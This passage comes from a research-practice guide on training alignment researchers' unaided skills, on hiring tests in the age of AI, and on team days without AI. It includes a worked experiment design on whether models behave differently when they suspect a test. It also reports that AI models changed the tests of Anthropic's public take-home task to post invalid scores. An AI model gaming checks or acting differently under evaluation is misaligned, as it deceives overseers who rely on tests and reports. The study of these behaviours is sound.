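3. The researcher reads the paper's method and decides, for each difference, whether the paper's choice is better, worse or just different, and why.
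4. The researcher predicts the main result, then reads it.

Nanda also recommends a shorter, five-minute exercise before testing a hypothesis. The researcher sets a timer, lists ways the hypothesis could be false, and turns each one into an experiment. For example, a truth probe might only detect likely text, so the researcher could test it on negated statements. Nanda doesn't ask people to do this without AI, and suggests trying a model as a critic too.

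Once the design is on paper, the researcher can forecast the results by giving probabilities to several yes-or-no outcomes. Each outcome needs to be specific enough to score, such as "compliance will fall by at least five percentage points" rather than "the effect will be large". Raymond Arnold, who works on the online forum LessWrong, practised forecasting on *Thinking Physics*, a textbook of multiple-choice puzzles about what happens next in a physical situation. *Solve Thinking Physics*, his account of the exercise, recommends writing a probability for every answer. Someone whose first and second choices are both wrong then learns more than if they had recorded only their favourite.

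Two people can also write separate experiment designs for the same question and then swap them. Each describes a way the other's design could give a positive result even if the hypothesis were false. Arnold's puzzle sessions have a similar structure, with 20 minutes alone, 20 with a partner and 20 discussing how to think better next time. Starting apart is useful because people in open brainstorming have to wait for others to speak and may hold back ideas for fear of judgment (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026, *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*).

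### A worked design: does a model behave differently when it suspects a test?

Safety tests are much less useful if models behave differently outside them. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often voiced suspicion that it was being tested.

The researcher has to choose a behaviour, such as complying with harmful requests, because the question doesn't specify one. The hypothesis is then that a model complies less often when it believes it is in a test.

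The obvious design compares a model's compliance on a safety benchmark with its compliance on similar requests from real conversations. Researchers should notice that format is a confounder. Benchmark prompts often follow rigid templates, such as multiple choice, while people write to chatbots more loosely, so the template alone could cause a difference in compliance.

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) shows how misleading this can be. Devbunova trained a probe on a small Llama model's activations to distinguish benchmark questions from users' messages. After another model had rewritten users' messages as benchmark questions, the probe labelled 94.5% of them as tests. It also missed every test prompt written as conversation. When the training data included both formats for both purposes, the probe labelled only 7.2% of the rewritten messages as tests. The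 study did not measure the model's behaviour, but format could distort a comparison of behaviour in the same way.

Comparing answers in which the model voices suspicion with answers in which it doesn't can also mislead, because the model may voice suspicion mostly on requests that it would refuse anyway. Some models also rarely voice it. Heidari and colleagues tested six open models and found no sign of it in at least 93.9% of each model's answers. Voiced suspicion also correlated only weakly (below 0.19) with the internal signal that a probe picked up. This suggests that voiced suspicion is a poor measure, though the probe may be a poor one too.

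It is better to change what the model believes. *Value Leakage* (2026), which examines how models' own values bias their answers, added a note telling the model that the prompt was part of an evaluation. The note reduced the bias in almost all the models tested. However, the baseline prompts had no note, and a note can change behaviour for reasons unrelated to testing.

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) is a good example. It tested 35 open models on 200 harmful requests with different framings and measured compliance in two ways.

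| Framing | Average compliance, AI grader | Average compliance, keyword search |
|---|---|---|
| Original request | 18.0% | 17.9% |
| Academic framing | 18.1% | 18.1% |
| A grader will assess the response | 13.2% | 17.4% |
| This is a real situation | 12.2% | 17.3% |

The note about a grader made models more careful, but telling them that the situation was real had a slightly larger effect. Someone who tried only the original request and the grader note would have missed the second result and concluded that suspecting a test makes models more careful. Perhaps any reminder that the answer matters has this effect. Extra words alone are a less likely explanation, because the academic framing made almost no difference on average.

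A five-minute list of what could go wrong might therefore lead to this design:

| How the result could mislead | What the researcher does about it |
|---|---|
| The model reacts to the format of test prompts | Write every request in both a benchmark format and a casual one |
| Any serious note makes the model careful | Compare a test note with a "real situation" note, a neutral note and no note |
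| The model doesn't believe the note | Ask it, in separate runs, how likely it is that this is a test |
| The model becomes less helpful in general | Include harmless requests |
| The note influences the grader | Remove it before grading, and check a sample of answers by hand |

With 200 harmful requests, two formats and four versions of the note, each model gives 1,600 answers. The main result, calculated separately for each format, is:

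effect = compliance with the "real situation" note − compliance with the test note

A positive effect supports the hypothesis. The researcher should work out in advance how small an effect the experiment can detect. Suppose the model changes its behaviour on 20 of the 200 requests when the note changes. The standard error of the effect is then about √20 / 200, or 2.2 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 4.4 points either way. In Nayan and colleagues' results, the two notes differ by only one point, in the opposite direction to the hypothesis. This experiment couldn't detect a difference that small in a single model.

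Even a clear result would show only how models respond to being told about a test. A model that infers from an implausible scenario that it is being tested might behave differently, so a follow-up could leave out the notes and vary how realistic the scenarios are.

### Scoring the forecasts

The Brier score is the average squared distance between forecasts and outcomes, where an outcome counts as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't:

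Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 0.5 scores 0.25. Suppose a researcher made three forecasts about Nayan and colleagues' results before reading them.

| Forecast | Probability | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The note about a grader will lower average compliance | 0.8 | Yes | 0.04 |
| It will lower compliance more than the "real situation" note does | 0.6 | No | 0.36 |
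| A keyword search will find at least half of the drop that the AI grader finds | 0.3 | No | 0.09 |

The score is 0.49 / 3 ≈ 0.163, which is better than forecasting 0.5 every time. Most of the error comes from the second forecast, so the researcher should spend the review on why a "real situation" note would make models careful.

People get their best expected Brier score, where lower is better, by stating the probability they actually believe. Someone who thinks an outcome is 60% likely can expect a score of 0.24 by saying 60%, but 0.40 by saying 100%.

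Three forecasts are far too few to measure anyone's judgment. If the second outcome had been yes, the score would have been 0.097. Arnold's own result also comes from too few trials. After two weeks of practice, Arnold aimed for 95% accuracy and got one of the last five puzzles wrong, but a person who really was right 95% of the time would miss at least one of five puzzles about 23% of the time. Scores also depend on how hard the questions are, so the fairest comparison is between people who forecast the same outcomes.

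### Whether early AI help fixes the framing

If a researcher asks a model for a design first, the model's framing of the problem may limit what the researcher thinks of afterwards. No study has tested this on experiment design. The closest is *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026), which studied reasoning from documents.

Zhi and colleagues asked 393 people to act as city council members and decide whether to accept a settlement from a company that had contaminated the water. Participants had seven documents, some of them unreliable, and either 10 or 30 minutes to write an essay explaining their decision. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to have access to a GPT-4o-based chatbot for the first third of that time, the last third, all of it or none of it. Essays earned points mostly for including valid arguments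 from a fixed list.

| Time for the essay | AI in the first third | AI throughout | AI in the last third | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 3.80 | 3.49 | 1.86 | 2.75 |
| 30 minutes | 4.51 | 4.71 | 5.77 | 5.76 |

Having AI from the start helped people who were short of time, but among those given 30 minutes, people who began alone scored higher. The effect of when people got AI clearly depended on how long they had (p < 0.001). The evidence that early access did harm is weaker, because no two of the 30-minute groups clearly differed. Pooling the two groups that began with AI and comparing them with the pooled two that began alone gives a gap of about 1.2 points, nearly three times its standard error by a rough calculation, but this comparison was chosen after seeing the results.

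The essays contain some signs of a fixed framing. People who began alone made about two more arguments of their own when they had 30 minutes instead of 10. People who began with AI added almost none with the extra time, even if they lost access after 10 minutes and worked alone for the other 20. These counts exclude any argument the chatbot gave them, including those they would have thought of anyway.

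They may also have run out of material because they had read less. Among people given 30 minutes, those who had AI throughout remembered less of the documents than those without it. Both groups rated their own critical thinking about the same, so a researcher whose thinking has narrowed in this way may well not notice.

Zhi and colleagues cite two studies with similar results. Kumar and colleagues found that AI explanations helped mathematics learners most after they had tried the problems themselves. Qin and colleagues found that writers who had a model throughout produced less original ideas than those who got it halfway through.

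Making people commit to an answer can also protect them from bad advice. In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested several ways of making people think before they accepted an AI's advice, including having them decide before seeing it. These designs reduced how often people followed wrong advice, but people tended to dislike the most effective ones. *Thinking Twice* (2026) uses a gentler version, in which people can skip the unaided attempt and go straight to ChatGPT. A compulsory attempt is probably better for practice, since the chess players who could ask for help whenever they liked asked more and more often.

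Not every study favours delaying the AI's answer. In *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, 552 adults practised checking health claims, with some seeing the AI's answer first and others seeing the evidence first. About eight days later, 474 of them judged new claims without AI. The evidence-first group did no better, and may have done slightly worse (odds ratio 0.79, 95% interval 0.62 to 1.00). The two groups' practice also differed in other ways, such as how they committed to and revised an answer, and the AI was always right. Judging a claim is a much narrower task than designing an experiment. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that working first always teaches more.

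Govers and colleagues compared teams with and without AI in ten workshops with 54 participants, who brainstormed the effects of new AI products. AI improved the quality of ideas about a chatbot companion but made little difference to those about a system that allocates kidneys. They recommend that AI offer only hints early on and help more with organizing and refining ideas later. Experiment design is probably closer to the specialized kidney task, though newer models may help more with it.

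Early AI help could also make different researchers' designs more alike. In a 2024 experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, readers rated short stories as more creative when the writers had received ideas from AI, but those stories also resembled one another more. If most alignment researchers start from the same few models' suggestions, they may all miss the same confounder, which is less likely when people design separately.

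For practice, it makes sense to start without AI and allow enough time for a complete attempt. Someone with ten minutes to plan an urgent experiment should probably ask a model first.

### Where the feedback comes from

The main weakness of these exercises is their feedback. *Thinking Physics* has an answer key, but a published design is only one reasonable choice, often shaped by budget and habit. In *My Research Process*, Nanda warns newcomers not to assume that everything in a paper was there for a good reason. A researcher whose design compared a "real situation" note with a test note would be wrong to mark it down just because *Value Leakage* used only a test note.

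Results are better feedback than someone else's design, but they can take a long time. Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher and co-founder of Anthropic, argues in *Research Taste Exercises* (2021) that testing an idea properly often takes months, so researchers get only a few verdicts on their taste each year. Olah suggests five ways to get quicker, if less reliable, feedback or to think about taste:

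- List research ideas, have a mentor rate each from 1 to 10, and discuss the disagreements.
- When someone else tries an idea you had, compare the result with what you expected.
- Ask other researchers how they choose problems.
- Read the history of science, and consider why some people pursued important directions that others ignored.
- Question the taste of your own research community, and make the best case for a rival one.

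These exercises are mostly for choosing problems, but the first two also work for designing experiments. Nanda adds that researchers should predict a mentor's answer before asking, then find out why it differed from their prediction.

Good mentors have little time, and they can be wrong. Olah's article quotes the AI researcher Christian Szegedy, who felt that most of his research errors came from listening to respected mentors' criticisms. Olah saw some truth in this but warned of survivorship bias, because people whose mentors were right to discourage them are less likely to tell their stories.

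A dated record of research ideas is a slower substitute for a mentor. Nicholas Carlini, who studies attacks on machine learning systems, published old research notes in *My research logfile*, ending in 2019 to leave time for hindsight. Carlini pursued only about one in five of the ideas that seemed worth writing down, so even a careful record leaves most ideas untested unless other people try them.

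Arnold's *Feedbackloop-first Rationality* calls the feedback loop "the primary product" of this kind of training. For design practice, this favours experiments that can run the same day, such as the one on test suspicion with a small open model. But people then practise on questions with quick answers, and may never practise the decisions that depend most on taste, such as which project to spend a year on.

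Arnold's later essay, *Skills from a year of Purposeful Rationality Practice*, recommends keeping at least three hypotheses in mind, because people with only two tend to treat all evidence as support for one or the other. Researchers can easily check for this in their own designs without a mentor. In an experiment on test suspicion, the three hypotheses might be that the model behaves better when watched, that any serious note makes it careful, and that it reacts only to format. Two people comparing designs could also adapt a checklist from another field, such as the 29 sets of questions about solving physics problems in Physics Today's *How to become a successful physicist*.

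### Using an AI critic afterwards

An AI critic is available at any hour and can review a tenth draft. It probably helps more than it harms when used after a full attempt. The best evidence comes from the people in Zhi and colleagues' study who had 30 minutes and could use AI only in the last ten. They made about as many arguments as people without AI, but their essays were less one-sided. Their numbers of arguments for and against the settlement differed by an average of 3.42, compared with 4.41 without AI. Eight people who had argued only against the settlement added an average of about two arguments in its favour, all of which the chatbot had also given.

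This shows that a critic brought in late can improve the current piece of work. Zhi and colleagues didn't test whether those people would write a more balanced essay next time without AI, which is what matters for practice.

The exercise loses most of its value if the researcher asks the AI for a better design, because they then only have to choose between two finished versions. They learn more by asking for the three most likely ways the design could give a positive result even if the hypothesis were false. The researcher accepts or rejects each criticism in writing, fixes the design without AI, and keeps a list of the flaws they missed. If "no matched control" appears on the list three times, the next session should start with matched controls.

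The critic may also flatter the researcher or raise false objections. Nanda suggests presenting the work as someone else's to get harsher criticism. Researchers can also add a known flaw to a copy of the design and see whether the model finds it. Most studies of timing provide little evidence about how people cope with bad advice. Kubilay and Mumcu (2026), in *AI Assistance and Student Problem Solving*, registered a trial that addresses this by varying both when teenagers receive an AI solution and whether it is correct.

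If the exercise is a test, such as a fellowship's assessment of applicants' research taste, the assessor should score the design before the applicant gets any AI feedback on it. Before running a real experiment, the researcher should always get that feedback, since missing a confounder could waste weeks of work.

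## Interview tasks and work trials without AI

A job candidate who secretly uses AI might get hired because of it, while a researcher gains little by doing so in a practice session. Employers who want to know what someone can do unaided therefore have to think harder about enforcement than researchers who practise for themselves.

Employers can use a supervised coding test, a live interview, a take-home task that the candidate does alone, or a work trial.

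| Format | What the employer can observe | How the employer can enforce a ban | What it costs the candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised coding test | The finished code and the automatic tests it passes | Identity checks, a camera and screen monitoring | One to five hours |
| Live interview | How the candidate reasons, asks questions and responds to hints | An interviewer watches, ideally in the same room | About an hour each time, often under stress |
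| Take-home task | The finished work and any explanation of it | Mostly by trusting the candidate, with questions afterwards | Two to 20 hours |
| Work trial | What the candidate tries first, how they handle a failed run, and how they work with others | The candidate works in the office on the employer's computer | Two days to several weeks, often paid |

Supervised tests have the most detailed rules. CodeSignal's *General Coding Assessment Rules and Setup* describes a 70-minute test in which candidates photograph their face and an identity document. They may look up how to add an item to a queue, but not how to build one, and they may not use AI even for syntax. However, CodeSignal lets employers turn AI use, monitoring and identity checks on or off, so a CodeSignal score doesn't by itself show that someone worked unaided.

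In a live interview, the employer can change the question halfway through and see how the candidate responds. Live interviews are less secure over video, however. *Engineering interviews in the era of agents*, by Elicit, a company that makes AI tools for researchers, mentions candidates who used AI in real time to answer screening questions and others who altered their appearance with AI filters.

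Being watched can also lower performance. In 2020 Mahnaz Behroozi and colleagues had 48 computer science students solve a programming problem at a whiteboard, either alone or while explaining their thinking to an interviewer. Those with an interviewer did less than half as well. Researchers seldom debug a training run while a stranger watches, so a live interview score partly measures composure. An employer could leave the candidate alone with an office computer that blocks AI, then come back to discuss the answer.

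A ban on AI is hardest to enforce in take-home tasks. In Shen and Tamkin's pilot study, about a quarter of the people told to work without AI used it despite explicit warnings, and a job candidate has more to gain from breaking the rule. Suppose 100 people apply, 25 secretly have a model do the task, and the model does as well as the best of the other 75. An employer who interviewed the top ten would mostly meet people who had cheated.

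OPM's *Can I use Artificial Intelligence (AI) tools* requires applicants taking the US government's online hiring tests to sign a statement that they worked without help. A false statement makes them ineligible for the job. This probably deters some people from getting help, but it doesn't detect those who do.

Work trials reveal the most about a candidate and are the most expensive. An employer can see whether someone investigates a suspiciously good result without being told to. METR's *Careers* lists an in-person trial of about two days, and METR pays for work tests and trials, subject to visa and other restrictions. A general listing METR created in January 2023 described a trial of one to four weeks. FAR.AI, an AI safety research non-profit, pays for a trial of one or two weeks, according to its *Research Engineer* advertisement.

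None of these listings mentions a ban on AI during the trial, so a work trial without AI for alignment researchers is better regarded as a proposal than an existing practice. A whole week without agents would also poorly simulate a job in which everyone else uses them. Setting aside one afternoon of the trial for unaided work would be more sensible.

### What alignment employers allow

The rules below come from Anthropic's *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* (2025), MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, the advertisements for Apollo Research's *AI Red Team Engineer* and UK AISI's *Misuse Red Team*, and the careers pages of METR and Redwood Research. MATS is a 12-week fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced AI safety researchers. Apollo tests models for deceptive behaviour and builds monitors for coding agents. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government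 body that studies the risks of advanced AI, and Redwood researches AI safety.

| Employer or programme | Tests and interviews | Published rule on AI | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Take-home tasks and live interviews | No AI in either, unless Anthropic says otherwise | Updated 10 July 2025 |
| MATS | A reasoning test, then, for empirical research, up to two assessments of coding and research taste; mentors may add their own tests | No AI writing in any part of the application unless a test or form permits it; MATS monitors this and may disqualify people | Applications closed 6 September 2026 |
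| Apollo Research | A three-hour take-home task and five interviews | AI allowed in the take-home task | Undated |
| UK AISI | One or two skills assessments and two to four interviews | Applicants may use AI for support but may not present its ideas as their own | Applications closed 30 September 2026 |
| METR | A code screen, take-home tasks, interviews and a work trial | None | Undated |
| Redwood Research | Not published | None | Undated |

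Employers that haven't published a rule on AI use may still give candidates one with the test. ARENA's rule for its applicant coding test is unclear.

In February 2025, Anthropic's application form asked people not to use AI assistants at any point in the process, partly so that the company could judge their "non-AI-assisted communication skills" (Willison, 2025). Fortune (2025) reported in July that Anthropic had relaxed this policy. Candidates may now use Claude to polish a first draft they wrote themselves and to prepare for interviews.

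It is unclear whether AISI allows AI in its technical tests. Government Digital and Data's *Prepare for your interview*, which covers digital jobs across the UK government, strictly prohibits AI in interviews and live assessments. AISI is part of a government department, but according to UK AISI's *Careers*, it tailors its hiring process for technical roles and can include take-home coding tests.

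MATS began enforcing its rule before stating it clearly. For the summer 2026 intake, it ran applicants' written answers through Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. MATS's *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?* reports that Pangram flagged at least one answer from 772 of 2,104 applicants, or 37%. Some of them may have used AI only to edit their English, according to the analysis, which recommends a more explicit policy. Pangram is designed for prose, so it provides little protection for a coding test.

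### Banning AI in the first test or supplying it

Elicit bans AI from some short coding tasks early in its hiring process, to check that candidates are fluent in a programming language. It also excludes AI from conversations about values, product sense and past system designs. In longer technical sessions, it expects candidates to use whatever AI tools they like, because its engineers now spend most of the day directing agents.

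In these sessions, Elicit can observe skills it couldn't see if it banned AI. One strong candidate spent the first ten minutes reading the specification and planning with an agent, and noticed a gap that most others missed. Many candidates approved long changes they couldn't realistically have read. This matters to alignment employers too, because someone who approves unread code in an interview will probably do the same in an experiment.

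MATS, by contrast, supplied an AI assistant in the coding test for its autumn 2026 intake. Giving everyone the same assistant prevents candidates from gaining an advantage by paying for a better one, but it can also add noise to the scores. In *My MATS 11.0 application experience*, an applicant describes struggling with confusing instructions and an assistant that was "frustratingly stupid". The applicant scored 435 out of 600, apparently one of the lower scores, and still got a place with mentors from OpenAI's safety team.

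Apollo's rule follows from the job, because Apollo Research's *We're hiring* asks for people who use coding agents every day. A ban would test them on a way of working that Apollo doesn't want. Mentors can also set their own rules. For people applying to MATS in August 2025, *Neel Nanda MATS applications open* set a research task of about 12 hours, with a maximum of 20, and strongly recommended using AI. Nanda wanted to see how well applicants would do research with the tools they would actually use.

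An employer can use both approaches. A short supervised test without AI can show whether someone understands code, and a longer task with AI can show whether they direct an agent well. The employer should score the two separately, because in a combined score, skill at directing agents could hide an inability to spot the agents' mistakes.

### How Claude overtook Anthropic's take-home task

*Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* (Hume, 2026) describes what happened to a task that Anthropic began using in early 2024 to hire performance engineers, who make AI training and other programs run faster. By January 2026, over 1,000 candidates had completed the task, and dozens of them worked at Anthropic.

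Candidates received a slow program for a simulated AI chip and had to make it faster. Their score was the number of clock cycles the program needed, so lower was better. The first version had a four-hour limit and included a bug they had to fix first. Anthropic allowed AI, contrary to its usual rule, because Hume expected a long problem to be hard for a model to solve completely.

That worked for more than a year. But by May 2025, over half of the candidates would have done better by handing the whole task to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4 then beat almost everyone's four-hour result. Hume used Opus 4 to find where it began to struggle, made that the new starting point, and cut the time to two hours.

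The second version lasted several months. Claude Opus 4.5 reached the pass mark in under an hour, then stopped because it had concluded, as most people do, that the chip's memory allowed no further improvement. When Hume told it what cycle count was possible, it found a way around the limit. After two hours, it had matched the best human score. The person who set that score had relied heavily on Claude 4, so the comparison does not show how well an unaided person could do.

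Some colleagues suggested banning AI. Hume decided against it because a ban would be hard to enforce and people still play a vital role in work they do with AI. Another suggestion was to pass only people who did much better than Claude alone. But candidates typically spend half of a two-hour test reading the problem, and Hume feared they would spend the rest trying to catch up with what Claude had already done.

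Hume first tried another realistic problem, rearranging data inside a chip, but Opus 4.5 solved that too. Many engineers have written about this problem, so Claude had plenty of examples to draw on. The replacement Anthropic adopted is a set of puzzles in a tiny, unusual programming language, inspired by a series of computer games. Candidates get no debugging tools and must decide whether to build their own, with AI if they like. Opus 4.5 failed the puzzle on which Hume tested it. Early scores correlated well with the quality of candidates' previous work, though Hume gives no figure.

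Hume regretted that the new task, which shows how people handle something unfamiliar, resembles the job less than the old one did. An employer that designs tasks the current model can't solve also has to keep replacing them. Elicit wrote a new take-home challenge, and Opus 4.5 solved it almost on the first attempt.

Anthropic released the original task for anyone to try with unlimited time. Hume reported that the best human solution was still well ahead of Claude's best, which took 1,363 cycles. On the first day, every submission below 1,300 cycles was invalid because a model had changed the tests to make the problem easier. A warning about cheating by AI models was later added to the task's instructions. Models have improved considerably since then, so the human lead may be gone, and it is unclear whether models still fail the puzzles.

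Employers can no longer use an unsupervised take-home task to measure unaided skill in this kind of work. Anyone willing to break the rule against using AI could have submitted a solution as good as the best candidate's.

### Do coding tests predict good research?

MATS (2026) is a collection of 31 analyses of how the MATS fellowship selects people. It is dated 10 May 2026 and appears on a site separate from MATS's own. The anonymous writer clearly had access to internal data, but it is unclear whether anyone at MATS checked the results. The results deserve less weight than those of a signed study, though few other alignment programmes have released anything comparable.

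MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares applicants' scores on a CodeSignal coding test with whether they were good enough for admission and how highly mentors rated them during the fellowship. For admission, it uses AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen successful applicant scored higher than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. For mentor ratings, it uses Spearman's ρ, which compares two rankings and is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

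| Cohort | Applicants | Successful | AUC for admission | Fellows with ratings | ρ with mentors' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 499 | 60 | 0.71 | 57 | −0.11 |
| 8 | 894 | 72 | 0.70 | 70 | −0.18 |
| 9 | 924 | 117 | 0.78 | 71 | +0.02 |

People with higher scores were clearly more likely to get into MATS, but their mentors didn't rate them more highly afterwards. Across the three cohorts pooled, the correlation between scores and mentor ratings was about −0.09, with a rough 95% interval from −0.23 to +0.05, so a strong positive relationship among the people admitted is unlikely.

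We don't know whether the test barred AI. The analysis counts scores marked "cheated" as zero, so some rule existed, but the analysis doesn't describe it. MATS used CodeSignal's Industry Coding Assessment, not the General Coding Assessment, whose strict rules are described above. The results therefore can't show whether unaided coding skill predicts good research. Counting "cheated" scores as zero may also have raised the AUC, since MATS presumably rejected most of those applicants.

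The mentors' ratings are also imperfect. Mentors scored fellows on their skill in the field, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission, but these scores mostly rose and fell together, with a single factor accounting for 60–70% of the variation. This suggests that mentors were largely recording a general impression, and a fellow who quietly wrote reliable code might not have made a strong one.

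The analysis recommends dropping the coding test or giving it less weight. The case for dropping it is weaker than it looks, because MATS has ratings only for the people it admitted.

### How admission can hide a real correlation

Suppose nine people apply to a fellowship. Each has a score of 1, 2 or 3 for coding and for research judgment, and every combination occurs once. Their later performance depends on both, with judgment counting twice:

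performance = coding + 2 × judgment

The fellowship admits anyone whose two scores add up to at least 5. The table shows everyone's performance, with the admitted people in bold.

| | Judgment 1 | Judgment 2 | Judgment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Coding 2 | 4 | 6 | **8** |
| Coding 3 | 5 | **7** | **9** |

Among all nine applicants, average performance rises with coding score, from 5 to 6 to 7. Among the three fellows, the one with a coding score of 2 performs at 8, and the two with a score of 3 average (7 + 9) / 2 = 8. Coding and performance are uncorrelated among the fellows, even though coding affects everyone's performance, because the weaker coder needed excellent judgment to get in, whereas one of the strong coders got in without it.

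If judgment counts three times instead of twice, the fellow with the lower coding score has a performance score of 11, and the other two average 10.5. The correlation between coding and performance is then −0.19, although better coding still improves everyone's performance. MATS's results could have arisen the same way, because its mentors also considered applicants' research, references and essays.

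The fellowship in the example gave coding and judgment equal weight in admission, although judgment mattered more. If it had admitted everyone with a predicted performance of at least 7, it would have taken four people, and those with better coding scores would still have done slightly better on average. A correlation near zero is therefore some evidence that MATS gave the coding test too much weight, but not good evidence that the test is useless, since MATS might do worse if it admitted people who can't code at all.

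*Does our composite predict an external work-test score?*, a MATS analysis in the collection, raises this problem. For the summer 2026 intake, 87 applicants completed a five-hour take-home task for mentors from Anthropic and OpenAI. Their task scores correlated only weakly with their coding test scores (ρ = 0.15, 95% interval −0.08 to 0.36). These applicants had already passed several rounds of selection, so the correlation would probably be higher among all applicants, according to the analysis.

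A test of research taste helped more than the coding test in predicting which applicants mentors would want. MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* found that adding the first part of the taste test to MATS's overall score raised the AUC by 0.051, compared with 0.011 for the coding test. The 0.051 gain could still be due to chance, since its interval just includes zero. It also reflects only how well the test predicts mentors' choices, and the coding test looked good by a similar measure before anyone compared it with fellows' later performance.

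MATS could get a better answer by admitting a few people without looking at their coding scores and comparing their progress with everyone else's. It could also ask mentors to rate fellows' code separately, without seeing the test results.

### Evidence from other kinds of work

Personnel psychologists have dealt with this problem for decades, because employers rarely learn how well the people they rejected would have done. Researchers usually correct for it with a formula, but in 2022 Paul Sackett, Charlene Zhang, Christopher Berry and Filip Lievens re-examined the main estimates and concluded that many earlier corrections had been too large.

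Their revised correlation with job performance was 0.42 for structured interviews, in which every candidate gets the same questions and interviewers follow a fixed scoring scheme. It was 0.33 for work samples, which are tasks taken from the job, and 0.19 for unstructured interviews. An influential 1998 review had put work samples at 0.54 and structured interviews at 0.51. If scores follow a bell curve, someone in the top half on the test has about a 61% chance of being in the top half at work when the correlation is 0.33, and about a 64% chance when it is 0.42.

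Both methods are useful, but neither identifies good staff reliably. The figures are also averages across many occupations and don't compare tests with and without AI. If people do a job with agents all day, a coding task without AI tests one skill that the job may require, rather than sampling the job itself. An employer therefore needs a separate reason to think that the skill matters.

That reason applies strongly to checking an agent's experiment. Elicit is considering a direct test of how well candidates review code that a model wrote. An alignment employer could adapt the idea, though this is only a proposal. Each candidate would get the same two short experiments, one sound and one in which correct answers leak into the training data. They would have 45 minutes in a supervised room, with the library's documentation but no AI, to decide which result they trust. They would earn points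 for finding the fault, predicting how fixing it would change the experiment's score, and accepting the sound experiment.

### What the tests train

Candidates prepare for what employers test. MATS advises applicants to practise coding challenges for research areas that test applicants' coding. Apollo doesn't use general coding puzzles, and suggests that applicants prepare by building simple monitors for coding agents and running them on their own sessions. Applicants who do this practise something close to alignment research, even if they aren't hired.

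About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026, so a change in one test can affect what many newcomers spend time on. An AI-free test may be one of the few immediate reasons they have to code without AI. But they will practise the kind of problem they expect, and someone who drills short puzzles may get little better at finding a data leak in an experiment. No study has compared alignment applicants' skills before and after such preparation.

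Applicants also tend to get little feedback. The successful MATS applicant spent 35–40 hours on the whole process and never learned their score on the research-taste test. Employers could make the task more useful to applicants by explaining common mistakes once everyone has finished, though they would then need a new task for the next round. Nanda designed the 12-hour research task to be worthwhile even for people who don't get in, and reports that candidates often learn a lot from it.

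Existing staff could do the same tasks to check their own skills. At Anthropic, Hume's colleagues tried the new puzzles before candidates did, and one colleague scored higher than any candidate at that point. They were checking that people could still beat Claude, so using such tasks to monitor staff remains a proposal.

A researcher who wants to try this could download Anthropic's original task and spend two hours on it without AI. The best human two-hour score, about 1,790 cycles, is a misleading target because that person had AI help. The task is also more about writing fast code than designing sound experiments. A colleague's unaided attempt at the employer's own test would be a better comparison. People who repeat a test benefit from remembering it, so repeated checks need new tasks of similar difficulty. Managers should probably not see individual results, because staff who fear for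 their jobs would have the same reason to cheat as candidates do.

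## Team days without AI

If only one researcher on a team gives up AI for a day, they get less done than colleagues who keep their agents, and some employers would notice. Meta and Uber track their engineers' AI use in performance reviews, according to the software industry newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer. In *Stack Underflow* (The New Atlantis, 2026), an engineer at a large technology company describes managers who warn staff not to fall behind on AI if they want to keep their jobs. The pressure may be easing in places, since Amazon has told its engineers that not every task needs AI (Kobie, *Our most prolific engineers…*, IT Pro, 2026).

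On a manual day the whole team stops using AI, so nobody falls behind a teammate, although the team may fall behind other teams. People who get stuck can ask colleagues who are working the same way. The team also finds out which tasks none of its members can do without AI. Someone practising alone may never notice that nobody remembers how to start an evaluation, because a colleague's agent can still start one.

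No alignment organization has published an account of a team day without AI. Most advice in the field favors using AI, and BlueDot Impact tells newcomers that the most productive AI safety researchers use it for coding. The day described next is therefore a proposal, though parts of it come from companies and research groups outside alignment.

### One day for a team of eight

A week before the team day, the team lead lists the work due that day and draws four pieces at random, one for each pair. Two people should be able to finish a piece, or clearly fail at it, in about five hours. The pieces might be a data loader for a new supervision experiment, a check of an agent's surprisingly good result, a one-page design for a follow-up, and a fix for an evaluation that keeps crashing.

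The assistance rule allows documentation, the team's own notes, ordinary search without AI summaries, and the models that the pairs are studying or using as graders. In an emergency, such as a leaked password, anyone may use AI but must note the time and the reason.

By the evening before a team day, each researcher stops their running agents at a point where the work can resume, and writes down what each agent had finished and what it was about to do. Training runs can continue because they follow a fixed script, but if one crashes, a person has to find out why. An agent can also keep running if stopping it would ruin a long experiment, as long as one named person watches it. Any AI monitor that checks agents for dangerous behaviour stays on while any agent is running.

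Each pair has a senior and a junior member. In the morning the junior types. When something breaks, the junior says what they think is wrong before the senior offers a diagnosis, then sees how the senior tracks down the fault. After lunch the two swap, because seniors may have lost more skill than they realize. The engineer in *Stack Underflow* had been coding for over a decade and could still explain the solution to a simple test problem, but gave up on coding it.

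The pairs keep a log of every point where they were stuck for more than ten minutes or wanted to ask an AI. In the last 45 minutes, the team goes through the logs and each pair answers a question about its work from another pair. The idea for this question comes from a standing rule in Columbia University's *Lab Policy on AI in Writing & Communication*. The rule requires members of one research group to know their code and experiments well enough to answer a labmate's first reasonable follow-up question without consulting an AI assistant. They also write the first drafts of papers without AI.

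### Ordinary work, a set exercise or a rehearsed outage

The day above uses the team's ordinary work. A team could instead give every pair the same exercise, or rehearse losing its AI service.

| Version | What happens | Main purpose | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
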